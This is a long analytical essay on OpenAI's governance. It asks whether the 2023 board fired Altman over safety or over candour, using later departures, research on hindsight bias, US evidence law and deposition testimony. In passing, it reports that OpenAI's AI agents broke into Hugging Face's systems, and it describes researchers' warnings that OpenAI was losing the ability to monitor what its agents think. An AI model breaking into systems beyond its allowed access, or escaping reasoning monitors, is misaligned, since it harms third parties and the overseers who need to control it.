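On 25 September 2024, Murati, McGrew and Zoph announced that they were leaving. None of them worked mainly on the long-term dangers of AI. Data Phoenix, a newsletter about AI, calls the departures unexpected, and Obsolete notes that they came during a fundraising round, when a company would especially want to keep a chief technology officer like Murati. If OpenAI was losing senior people in every department, the loss of Leike and Sutskever looks less remarkable.

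Murati's departure may not be an example of normal turnover, however. The directors made her interim chief executive when they fired Altman, and she had complained about his management herself, so she could have left over the same dispute. McGrew and Zoph are better comparisons, but there are only two of them.

The number of people who left is more useful than their names for judging whether ordinary turnover explains the departures. If a fifth of OpenAI's staff left every year, a rate invented for illustration, about 4 of Kokotajlo's 30 safety people would be expected to leave in the first eight months of 2024. If a third left every year, it would be 6 or 7. He counted about 14. His figures are rough, and people on the same team tend to leave together, so a formal test would mean little. But his count would have to be wrong by half or more before ordinary turnover could plausibly explain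 the departures. If the whole company had lost people at the same rate as the safety staff, around 360 of the 770 employees it had the previous November would have left by August, and nobody reported anything like that.

Turnover is a more plausible explanation for the exits of summer 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Lightcap, chief revenue officer Denise Dresser and Altman's deputy Fidji Simo all left within about a month, as did the heads of ethics and safety and the chief futurist. One source described the exits as a long-overdue removal of weak managers before the IPO, though Simo had been on leave for health reasons. Since the head of safety left within weeks of the chief revenue officer, a dispute over safety is only one of several plausible causes.

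Other companies lose safety staff too. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* describes several departures from AI companies in one week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a two-page letter about constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and two more cofounders left Elon Musk's xAI, which had by then lost half of its founders. Anthropic had never had a boardroom coup, so staff at these companies evidently sometimes resign on principle without one, although a single resignation at Anthropic is not comparable to losing most of a team.

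The best comparison is an earlier wave of departures from OpenAI itself, which lost a group of prominent people concerned with safety at the end of 2020 and in 2021. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark went on to found Anthropic. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, also left, and by 2024 was head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. OpenAI had seen one such wave in the eight years before the 2023 firing. Taken at face value, that makes the chance of another in any given year about one in eight. One event is far too few to establish a rate, but it suggests that a second wave within a year of the firing was probably not a coincidence.

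The 2021 departures also suggest that OpenAI could lose its safety staff without a failed firing. If a quarrel with Altman was enough to drive people out in 2021, a similar quarrel could have done so again in 2024, and the 2024 departures would then reveal a conflict older than November 2023. Some of the 2021 group reportedly tried to get the board to remove Altman, which supports this reading. But the earlier departures don't show what kind of conflict it was. Those researchers cared about safety and some reportedly wanted Altman gone, and one can't confidently say more than that about Sutskever.

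### Cases from 2026

OpenAI dissolved another team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. Altman had announced it on the day Murati left and given it the job of promoting the company's mission. Platformer reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven members to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI said that fast-moving companies reorganise routinely and that the seven would be doing similar work. Achiam told Platformer that the team's research was "wrapping up". He left OpenAI in July after almost nine years and did not point to one specific reason, according to AInauten's *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report.

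In 2024, Leike and Sutskever resigned and OpenAI then dissolved their team. Here OpenAI dissolved the team first, nobody resigned in protest, and the team's leader stayed for another five months. That looks more like the pattern Newton had seen at Meta and Google, where companies set up idealistic teams and later absorb them. Other changes that summer fit this pattern. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that the company was merging its safety and research work under a new vice-president as Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had broken up the Preparedness team. OpenAI denied this in a statement to ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026) and said that the relevant research leaders now reported to a new head of safety, Saachi Jain. If OpenAI regularly rearranges its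 safety teams, the end of Superalignment needs no special explanation and is weaker evidence about what happened in 2023.

More seriously, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026. The fullest account is The Wall Street Journal's, available in the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026). On 1 September, The Information had published a story claiming that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it stronger while revealing less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source, and its investigators asked the three and some other employees to meetings. They suspected that Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, was the leaker, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of the chats with him on Signal had disappearing messages switched on. A week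 later the company fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

OpenAI said the researchers had broken "clear policies" on sensitive information. In a statement on 9 October, printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), its research leaders wrote of "a significant breach of trust" and said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They added that they had supported the researchers' work and would not argue the details in public.

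The researchers deny leaking anything. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the nonprofit that investigated how the company's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and did not put this in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni had argued inside the company for an industry promise not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He says he had permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets first. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires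 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he thinks OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests" of the company.

Wang's case is the hardest to explain. She says the company's stated reason was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She also says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access almost a year earlier and had reported the one sensitive message she opened by mistake. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem, which leaves no specific public accusation against Wang.

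OpenAI had reason to be nervous. An article had just described a design that the company regarded as secret, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) mentions that a man accused of bugging its meeting rooms had been arrested a few weeks earlier. Balesni himself seems unsure of the motive. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* (2026) quotes him as partly wishing that it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". It would help to know what happened to the other employees whom the investigators questioned. If they had been equally careless with information but did not work on safety, and kept their jobs, the researchers' suspicion would look much stronger.

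Several reports, including The Free Press Journal's, compare the case to Aschenbrenner's. Both times OpenAI alleged that someone had mishandled information, the accused said that safety was the real reason, and outside safety researchers were involved. Wang wrote that "we were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances", though she named nobody. The repetition makes Aschenbrenner's account of 2024 somewhat easier to believe, but it is also consistent with OpenAI having always been strict about secrets. Neither explanation is evidence about why the directors fired Altman. Balesni and Korbak have no first-hand knowledge of that decision, because they joined OpenAI only after publishing a paper in 2025.

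Korbak also predicted that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. The company did not break with METR. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will assess its safety work from inside. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who say the terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and one critic said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that such arrangements have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen them. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but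 noted that METR had proposed a broader assessment than the one it got. All three dismissed researchers described the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

### Why later evidence says less about 2023

OpenAI has changed greatly since its board fired Altman. Of the four directors who voted to remove him, only D'Angelo remains, and the company has had a new legal structure since October 2025. The staff have changed almost as much. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026, saying its "culture is broken". *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes his article in The Atlantic, where he wrote that his three and a half years there made him "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". He must have joined in about the spring of 2023, only months before the firing.

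The dispute has also changed. Korbak and Balesni were worried about losing the ability to read the reasoning that models write out. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in late 2024, so this worry could not have been a director's reason for voting to fire Altman in 2023.

Such evidence can weaken quickly, because old conflicts can end and new ones can begin. As an invented example, suppose that a company with a conflict over safety still has one a year later with probability 0.8, and that a company without one acquires one within the year with probability 0.3. After one year, finding a conflict is about 2.7 times (0.8/0.3) as likely if there was one at the start. After three years at the same rates, the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.525, and the ratio is only about 1.2. With the starting figures used earlier, in which half of the companies had a conflict and three in ten had a board that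 acted on safety, proof of a conflict one year on would raise the probability of a safety motive from 0.30 to 0.39, and proof three years on would raise it only to 0.32.

Altman and Brockman ran OpenAI in 2023 and still run it, so evidence about how Altman habitually behaves should lose relevance much more slowly than evidence about a team or a committee. This favours the view that the board fired him over candour more than the view that it fired him over safety, because the directors' stated complaint was about him personally. They had complained about what he told them in private, so public promises that anyone could check are less relevant. That applies to the argument that he promised the Superalignment team a fifth of the company's compute, and outside assessors the same access as employees, and that OpenAI delivered less in both cases.

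## What psychology and law say about judging motives afterwards

Readers today know that OpenAI's safety team fell apart six months after the firing, but the directors could not have known this when they voted. Psychologists have measured how such knowledge distorts people's view of earlier events, and American courts have rules for a similar problem that arises when they decide why an employer fired somebody.

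### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic study of hindsight in 1975, and a medical journal reprinted it as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). He gave Israeli students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. In that passage, the Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men but fought bravely on ground that suited them, while the British commanders were used to fighting in the plains. Fischhoff listed four possible outcomes and asked the students to judge from the passage how probable each had been.

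He divided the students into five groups. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four also read a sentence that gave one of the outcomes as the true one, so three of those groups were reading something false. The English-speaking students gave these average answers:

| Outcome | Probability from students told no outcome | Probability from students told that this one happened |
|---|---|---|
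| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff got the same result with a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and with two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students thought an outcome more probable if he had told them it happened, whether or not it really had. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points. Only about 2 per cent of students who had been told an outcome gave it a probability of 100 per cent.

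Students' views of which facts had mattered also depended on which outcome they believed had occurred. Hebrew-speaking students rated the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 4.28 among those who knew no outcome, 5.78 among those who believed the British had won, and 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

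The students may have been right to raise their estimates, because an outcome is evidence about the situation that produced it, and nobody can say what the correct probability of a British victory was. Fischhoff therefore ran two more experiments in which the task had a right answer. He told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have done without knowing it. Their estimates still rose by 9.2 points on average. He then asked 94 students to guess how students elsewhere who did not know the outcome had answered. Those who had been told an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the original 10.8, so the students either did not notice how knowing the outcome had changed their judgement or could not undo the change.

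The same thing happens to people's memories of their own opinions. Just before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the events they thought had happened.

Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment from Fischhoff's 1975 study with 890 people and found the effect again. It averaged 0.60 standard deviations, which psychologists would call medium-sized. Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025) also tried to repeat Fischhoff's study but failed to find the effect. Both also asked about symptoms of depression, and they may report the same data. So this well-known effect is probably real, but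 its size is uncertain.

### What hindsight does to readers of the firing

Nobody seems to have run Fischhoff's experiment on the firing. If his results carry over, readers who know about the May 2024 departures will overestimate how likely the end of the Superalignment team looked in November 2023. They will also give more weight to facts that point towards it, such as Sutskever's reported anger over customised chatbots, and less to the long quarrel over empty board seats. If the team had survived and Altman had instead fallen out with a second board over his investments, they might well have given more weight to the quarrel.

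Fischhoff's third experiment is the closest to this case, because explaining the firing means working out what other people thought before they knew how things would turn out. Students who knew an outcome overestimated how well people who didn't know it would have predicted it. Readers are likely to make the same mistake about the directors by supposing that they saw the collapse coming, and may then conclude that they fired Altman to prevent it. Fischhoff did not test that last step, because he asked about the probability of events and not about anyone's reasons.

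Casey Newton changed his mind about the firing without citing anything new about the directors' thinking, which looks like an example of judging motives by later events. But the departures were also real evidence about the company, and he may have learned from them. Two articles by one writer are not enough to tell which it was.

The Atlantic proposed the safety explanation within days of the firing, so hindsight did not create it. Hindsight makes any outcome seem more predictable, including Altman's return. People who know that he was back within five days probably exaggerate how obvious it was that the firing would fail, and so think worse of the directors than they should. A hindsight effect of about ten points would not convince a sceptic, but it might sway someone who was unsure.

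### Good outcomes and good decisions

Knowing how a decision turned out can also change how people rate its quality, which is a separate effect from hindsight bias about how likely the outcome was. In the first of five studies in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His doctor decided to go ahead. Students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions. When the researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but those seven showed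 the bias too.

Another of the studies used bets, so the students could not suspect the decision-maker of knowing more than they did. A man chose between a certain $200 and an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200 instead, they rated that decision 15.1 if the bet would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

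The original study had only twenty students, but its result has held up better than Fischhoff's. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues gave the heart case to 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The effect was between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, larger than in the original, and it appeared even among people who said outcomes should not count.

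This predicts that people will misjudge the firing by what happened afterwards. Knowing that safety staff left will tend to make the board's decision look good, while knowing that Altman returned in triumph will tend to make it look bad. Readers who know both facts will be influenced in both directions. The directors knew neither fact when they decided, so neither can make their reasoning better or worse.

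Inferring a motive takes a further step, perhaps assuming that a decision that looks wise must have had a noble reason. Baron and Hershey did not test this, but they open with a passage from 1662 by the French philosopher Antoine Arnauld, who complained of "the evaluation of the intention of an act in terms of the act's outcome". They also point out that an outcome may be a clue to what a decision-maker thought was likely, but not to what the decision-maker wanted. If a patient dies, you may suspect that the surgeon knew the operation was risky, but you have learned nothing about how much the surgeon valued the patient's life. The loss of the safety team may likewise be a clue that the directors had grounds for concern, but not to whether they cared about that more than about being lied to.

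Their remark covers only outcomes the decision-maker did not choose. Sutskever chose to resign, so his resignation can be evidence of what he wanted, though he may have left for other reasons.

### The knowledge an employer did not have

The main American authority on reasons discovered after a firing is the Supreme Court's decision in *McKennon v. Nashville Banner Publishing Co.* (1995). A Tennessee newspaper company fired Christine McKennon at 62, after she had worked there for some thirty years. The company said it was cutting costs, but she thought the reason was her age, and sued. In pretrial testimony, she admitted that in her last year she had copied confidential financial papers and taken them home as "insurance" because she feared for her job. The company then wrote to fire her a second time, saying it would have fired her at once if it had known about the copying. To get the case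 dismissed, it conceded that it had discriminated against her but argued that the copying meant she could recover nothing.

Two lower courts agreed with the company, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed them. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the employer "could not have been motivated by knowledge it did not have". The law forbids firing people because of their age, so a court has to establish the employer's motive at the time of the firing. The later discovery still affected what McKennon could win, because a court would not normally order a company to take back somebody it could lawfully fire the next day. But to limit her compensation on this ground, the company had to prove that it would have fired her for the copying alone.

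The Court accepted the copying as evidence for one purpose but not another, and the 2024 departures ought to be treated the same way. They may help to show that the directors were right to fire Altman, as the copying helped to show that the newspaper could have fired McKennon, but they cannot have been a reason for firing him.

Leike's resignation cannot have been a reason for firing Altman because it came afterwards, whereas McKennon's copying took place before the company fired her. The conditions Leike described are more comparable to the copying. If safety had taken second place to products "over the past years", as he wrote, then this was already true in November 2023, and the directors could have acted on it if they knew. A director could also have voted to fire Altman out of fear that he would weaken the safety team, and that fear would have been a motive even if the team had later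 flourished. But evidence from the time is needed to show such a fear, because readers who know that it came true will find it easy to imagine.

The rule also limits how the directors can defend their vote. A director who first heard of the exit agreements when Vox exposed them may feel more confident that the vote was right, but cannot cite the agreements as a reason for it.

The Court contrasted McKennon's case with an earlier one, *Mt. Healthy*, in which the employer had both a lawful and an unlawful motive when it acted. The employee in that case could not win if the lawful motive alone would have led to the same decision. Asking which motive was decisive for the board is similar. If all four directors would have fired Altman for lack of candour alone, worry about safety could have been a real motive for some of them without being decisive.

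### What the board knew

Lower courts have had to decide what counts as knowing. In *Hedberg v. Indiana Bell Telephone Company, Inc.* (1995), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the case of Donald Hedberg, a manager who lost his job in a restructuring while he was seriously ill. In September 1992 he told his supervisor that he might be ill and asked him to keep it private. On 12 October the department heads included Hedberg among those to be dismissed. They swore that they had not known he was ill. Hedberg argued that his supervisor reported to one of them and must have told that person.

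The judges called this "unsupported speculation" and held that an employer cannot fire somebody "because of" a disability that it does not know about. Hedberg also pointed to notes from the meeting that described him as lacking work ethic and not coming to work, which he said were effects of his illness. The court replied that lateness has many causes, few of them medical, so an employer who notices it does not necessarily know about the disease. But it allowed that some symptoms, such as frequent seizures at work, are so obvious that one can infer the employer knew, and that an employer cannot escape liability by deliberately staying ignorant.

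A 2015 case from the Court of Appeals of Washington, *Mitch Michkowski v. Snohomish County*, is even closer to a boardroom vote. A district court employee claimed that he was fired for raising concerns about the safety of bailiffs. Several judges had voted to fire him, and he lost the case because he had no evidence that they knew of his complaints.

The same test can be applied to what the departing staff of 2024 complained about or brought to light:

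| Matter | Did it exist by 17 November 2023? | Which of the four voters could have known? |
|---|---|---|
| The resignations and the end of the Superalignment team | No | None |
| Safety taking second place to products | Yes, by Leike's account | Sutskever at first hand, the others if someone told them |
| The team's shortage of computing power | Disputed | Sutskever, if it had begun |
| The exit agreements | Probably, since the terms were in papers that staff signed on joining | Not known |
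| Aschenbrenner's security memo | Unclear, because he did not date it | Any of them who were among the board members he sent it to |

Leike and Sutskever led the same team, so it is safe to assume that Sutskever knew most of what Leike later complained about. The claim that he must have told Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo resembles Hedberg's argument that his supervisor must have told the department heads. The argument is stronger here, because Sutskever was trying to persuade his fellow directors and had written them a memo, while Hedberg's supervisor had promised the department heads nothing and had been asked to keep the matter secret. But Sutskever could have based his case against Altman entirely on Altman's alleged lies.

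A dated email, page of notes or board paper from before the vote would settle much of this if it showed that an outside director had heard that the safety team lacked resources or that the company was skipping its own precautions. A record of a director asking Altman about either problem would be better, because it would also show that the director cared. A director's later testimony about who said what would be some evidence, and stronger if the other person confirmed it. Evidence that many employees were worried, or that a director has since agreed with Leike, would not be enough.

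The court's point about symptoms is harder to apply. A director could have treated Altman's alleged overstatement of the safety approvals for GPT-4 as just a lie, much as the managers at Indiana Bell saw only a man who came in late. But anyone whose job was to see that AGI was safe would probably notice that the lie was about safety checks. In that respect, the incident is more like the seizures than the lateness. A misleading remark about who wanted Toner off the board is more like the lateness.

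### Statements of intention and statements of memory

Courts also treat what people say about their present state of mind differently from what they say about the past. The rule against hearsay generally stops a court from using an out-of-court statement to prove that what it says is true, because nobody could cross-examine the speaker at the time. In *Shepard v. United States* (1933), an army doctor appealed against his conviction for murdering his wife, who had told her nurse, "Dr. Shepard has poisoned me." Prosecutors argued that her words could be used because they showed she wanted to live, which made suicide less likely.

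The Supreme Court threw out the conviction. Justice Benjamin Cardozo explained that courts accept statements of what a speaker intends to do, but not statements of memory offered as proof of what happened. In 1892 the Court had allowed a man's letters about his plan to travel with somebody called Hillmon. Mrs Shepard, however, was describing something another person had already done. Cardozo thought that ignoring this difference would leave almost nothing of the hearsay rule, since nearly any accusation reveals something about the accuser's state of mind. He also did not believe that a jury could hear her words and consider them only as evidence of her will to live.

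Rule 803(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence admits a statement of the speaker's "then-existing state of mind (such as motive, intent, or plan)" but excludes "a statement of memory or belief to prove the fact remembered or believed", unless it relates to the validity or terms of the speaker's will.

If a director had written on 16 November 2023 that she was going to vote against Altman because she could not trust him, her message would satisfy the rule. Toner's May 2024 interview would not, because she was recalling her reasons from six months earlier. She could still give the same account as a witness in court, where lawyers could question her. Leike's thread is good evidence of how he felt about OpenAI in May 2024, but as evidence of what the company was like in 2022 and 2023 it is a statement of memory, as is Kokotajlo's account of why he left. The Nixon study is a reason to be careful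 with both, because people whose fears have come true tend to remember having been surer of them than they were.

A document written before the vote can help explain it even if the document is full of hearsay. Sutskever's memo listed things that others had told him about Altman, and a court might well refuse to treat it as proof that Altman did them. But the memo can still be evidence of why the directors voted as they did, because their reasons depended on what they had read and believed, whether or not it was true.

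### Later acts as evidence of motive

Under Rule 404(b), a court may not use another crime, wrong or act to prove a person's character and so show that the person acted "in accordance with the character" on a particular occasion. It may admit the same act for another purpose, such as proving motive, intent, plan or knowledge. The usual reason for the ban is that jurors give bad character too much weight, or punish people for what they did on other occasions.

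The wording does not say that the other act must come first, and many federal courts have admitted later ones. Suppose a man says he did not know that the parcel he carried in March contained cocaine. If he was selling cocaine from similar parcels in June, that helps show what he knew in March. Judges consider how similar the two acts are and how far apart in time, and they can still exclude the later one if it would be much more prejudicial than helpful.

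The act would normally have to be that of the person whose motive is in question, so most of the 2024 departures would not qualify, because the people who left had not voted on the firing. Sutskever's resignation and his founding of Safe Superintelligence might. A lawyer could offer them as evidence that in November 2023 he already aimed to keep the development of superintelligence away from commercial pressure. The lawyer could not use them to argue that he generally puts safety first and therefore must have done so when he voted. These two arguments are hard to tell apart in practice, and a judge would want to know what connected the new company with the vote, beyond Sutskever's role in both.

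Many arguments about Altman's later conduct have the forbidden form. Someone who cites the computing power that the Superalignment team did not get, or the limited access that OpenAI gave outside assessors in 2026, to show that he misled the board in 2023 is arguing from character. Even if the argument is sound, it is about whether Altman was candid, while the directors' motive depends on whether they thought he was.

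### Where the courtroom rules fit badly

Rules of evidence exist partly to protect defendants from juries, a concern that doesn't apply to historians. Courts exclude character evidence, for example, largely because it persuades people too easily. The obvious way to judge how likely these directors were to act on a conflict over safety is to look at their past work and writing, which is an argument from character. A historian can use that argument while trying not to rely on it too heavily. Historians can also use hearsay with similar caution. Most of what the public first learned about the events of November 2023 came from unnamed people talking to reporters, and a court would exclude nearly all of it.

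In firing cases, courts also tend to consider whether one particular reason, such as age, played a part, and they treat the employer as a single person. The four OpenAI board members who voted to fire Altman may have had different reasons, and no law forbade them to fire him over safety or over candour. Courts have therefore had little need to separate two lawful motives that overlap as much as these do.

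The greatest difference from a lawsuit is how to treat missing evidence. Hedberg had to produce some evidence that the managers knew he was ill, and his case ended when he could not. That is reasonable where each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses before a judge decides. For a long time nobody outside OpenAI could do either, and the company published little more than a summary of WilmerHale's review. In 2024, the lack of public evidence that Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo knew about the safety team's troubles was therefore a weak reason to think that they did not.

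## What documents and sworn testimony say about 2023

For more than a year after the firing, the public had little from inside the boardroom except short statements, Toner's interview and anonymous reports. More came out through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who cofounded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. He sued the company, Altman and Brockman in 2024, claiming that they had abandoned the nonprofit's mission to enrich themselves. A magistrate judge allowed the lawyers to ask about November 2023, and by the end of the trial in May 2026, three of the four directors who fired Altman had given accounts under oath. Journalists had also obtained some of the documents behind the vote. The date of each item matters because nobody could have adjusted a document written before the vote to fit the departures of 2024.

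### Papers from before the vote

The oldest documents are more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while at OpenAI, where he led safety work before leaving to help found Anthropic. The New Yorker drew on them for its April 2026 investigation. According to Tech Brew, his main safety demand when Microsoft first invested in 2019 was to preserve the Charter's promise to join forces with a safety-conscious rival that got close to AGI first. As the deal closed, he learned that Microsoft had gained a veto over any such merger. He concluded in his notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". Amodei's safety concerns were thus already tied to distrust of Altman four years before the firing. But he left OpenAI almost three years before the vote, and no report suggests that the directors had read his notes.

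They did read Sutskever's memo. In a deposition (sworn questioning by lawyers before a trial) on 1 October 2025, he explained how he came to write it. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had already told Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo what he thought of Altman when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked if he had screenshots. He put together a 52-page memo, with most or all of the screenshots coming from Murati. He sent it only to those three, in a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked what action he had thought appropriate, he answered, "Termination." He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

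So the outside directors had heard the accusation and wanted proof. This memo shows what material three of the voters had when they decided, which none of the 2024 resignations can show.

On the memo's first page, Sutskever accuses Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Later parts describe Altman telling Sutskever and Sutskever's eventual successor, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run, and retaliating against Murati after she gave him feedback. The memo also alleges that Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Altman maintains that it never fired him. Most of this supports the candour reading, but some also supports the power reading, because Sutskever was complaining partly about his own treatment.

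One part of the memo concerns a safety review, which Murati later described under oath. Another part is hard to reconcile with the view that the board fired Altman over safety. Amodei had once demanded to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired, and Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these demands. Sutskever testified that his overall sense was that they were unfair and that Altman should have refused outright. A director whose main complaint was that Altman neglected safety would be unlikely to fault him for being too soft on the company's safety lead.

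It is unclear whether the memo mentioned safe AGI. Piedmont Exedra (2026), a Californian local news site that covered the trial, reports that the memo accused Altman of creating "an environment not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". In a report carried as Business Standard's *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*, Reuters instead reports that Sutskever said in court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. Observer also reports this as testimony. Perhaps a lawyer read him the narrower phrase and he answered with the broader one. If the narrower phrase is in the memo, Sutskever connected Altman's conduct to AI safety in writing before he voted, but if he said it only in court, it is a recollection from thirty months later.

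The two versions mean much the same thing. Sutskever thought that people who are lied to and set against each other cannot do difficult work well, and OpenAI was trying to do the difficult work of building safe AGI. His complaint was about dishonesty and bad management, which could be a problem at any organisation doing difficult work, but it was more serious at OpenAI because safety was at stake.

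### Toner's interview and the books of 2025

After the board's short statement, the next detailed account from a director who had voted to fire Altman was Toner's interview in May 2024. It came eleven days after Leike's thread, when many people would have been receptive to a story about neglected safety, but she still put Altman's lying first. She included safety among the subjects on which he had misinformed the board, and argued that he could explain away any single incident but not the whole pattern. Her account supports the view that the board fired him for a lack of candour. It also helps to explain why the board struggled to justify its decision in November 2023, since small deceptions are unconvincing when heard one at a time.

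Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI was excerpted in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the excerpt, the board voted on 16 November, the day before the announcement. In Hagey's account, Murati told directors about her doubts, and she, Toner and Sutskever then began to document Altman's conduct. At one meeting after the firing, Murati and other executives told the directors they had thirty minutes to explain themselves or resign, or the executive team would quit. Altman overstated the safety approvals for GPT-4 in the winter of 2022, so at least one outside director had a safety-related grievance that did not depend on Sutskever's memo.

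Hagey's book, which relied on insiders, supports the view that the board fired Altman over his lack of candour. Karen Hao's book, published two months later, offers better evidence of a safety motive, but only for Sutskever, and only through people around him who said he was losing faith in Altman as the person to bring AGI into the world. Neither book is as strong a source as a dated document, though their accounts gave the lawyers claims to test.

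### Sutskever's deposition

Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, showed Sutskever a passage in which Hagey wrote that Sutskever had been waiting for the make-up of the board to allow Altman's removal. He agreed. He said he had been waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession. He objected to the word "planning", saying that removal had not been feasible before then. When Eddy asked how long he had been considering it, he said, "At least a year."

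Sutskever's doubts about Altman therefore date from November 2022 or earlier. OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, so its treatment of the team cannot have started them. The commercial rush that followed ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022 probably didn't start them either. A shortage of computing power in the autumn of 2023 could have strengthened doubts he already had. He may also have had an older worry about safety, since Leike thought OpenAI had neglected it for years. But the safety explanation relies most on the departures for its claim that Sutskever turned on Altman because of what happened to his team, and that claim gets the order of events wrong.

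His answer about the board's make-up also suggests that the view that the firing was a power struggle best explains its timing. The quarrel over empty seats explains why the vote took place in November 2023 and not a year earlier, but it does not explain why he wanted Altman gone.

Sutskever disagreed with Toner over her October 2023 paper, which praised Anthropic. Of the matters in dispute, this one looks most like a disagreement about safety. He found the paper "a strange thing for her to do" and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He had discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point he supported her leaving. Within weeks he voted with her to remove Altman, so their votes did not rest on a shared view of the paper.

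Perhaps the best evidence that the outside directors had a safety motive is Sutskever's testimony that, a day or two after the vote, they considered a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He said Toner told the other directors about the proposal, but he did not know which side had approached the other. The directors held a call with Anthropic, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, but the proposal soon failed because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. Sutskever said he was "very unhappy about it", while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all.

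The directors' interest in merging with Anthropic, a rival laboratory known for its caution, suggests that they wanted more than a more honest chief executive, since they had plenty of other candidates for that. It also fits the Charter, which told them to help a safety-conscious rival in some circumstances. But they had just removed their chief executive, the executives were telling them that OpenAI would collapse, and Anthropic's founders already knew the company. The board could have taken the proposal seriously for those reasons, whatever its reasons for firing Altman. The account also comes only from Sutskever, who gave it two years later. He opposed the merger, so he cannot have voted to fire Altman in order to bring it about.

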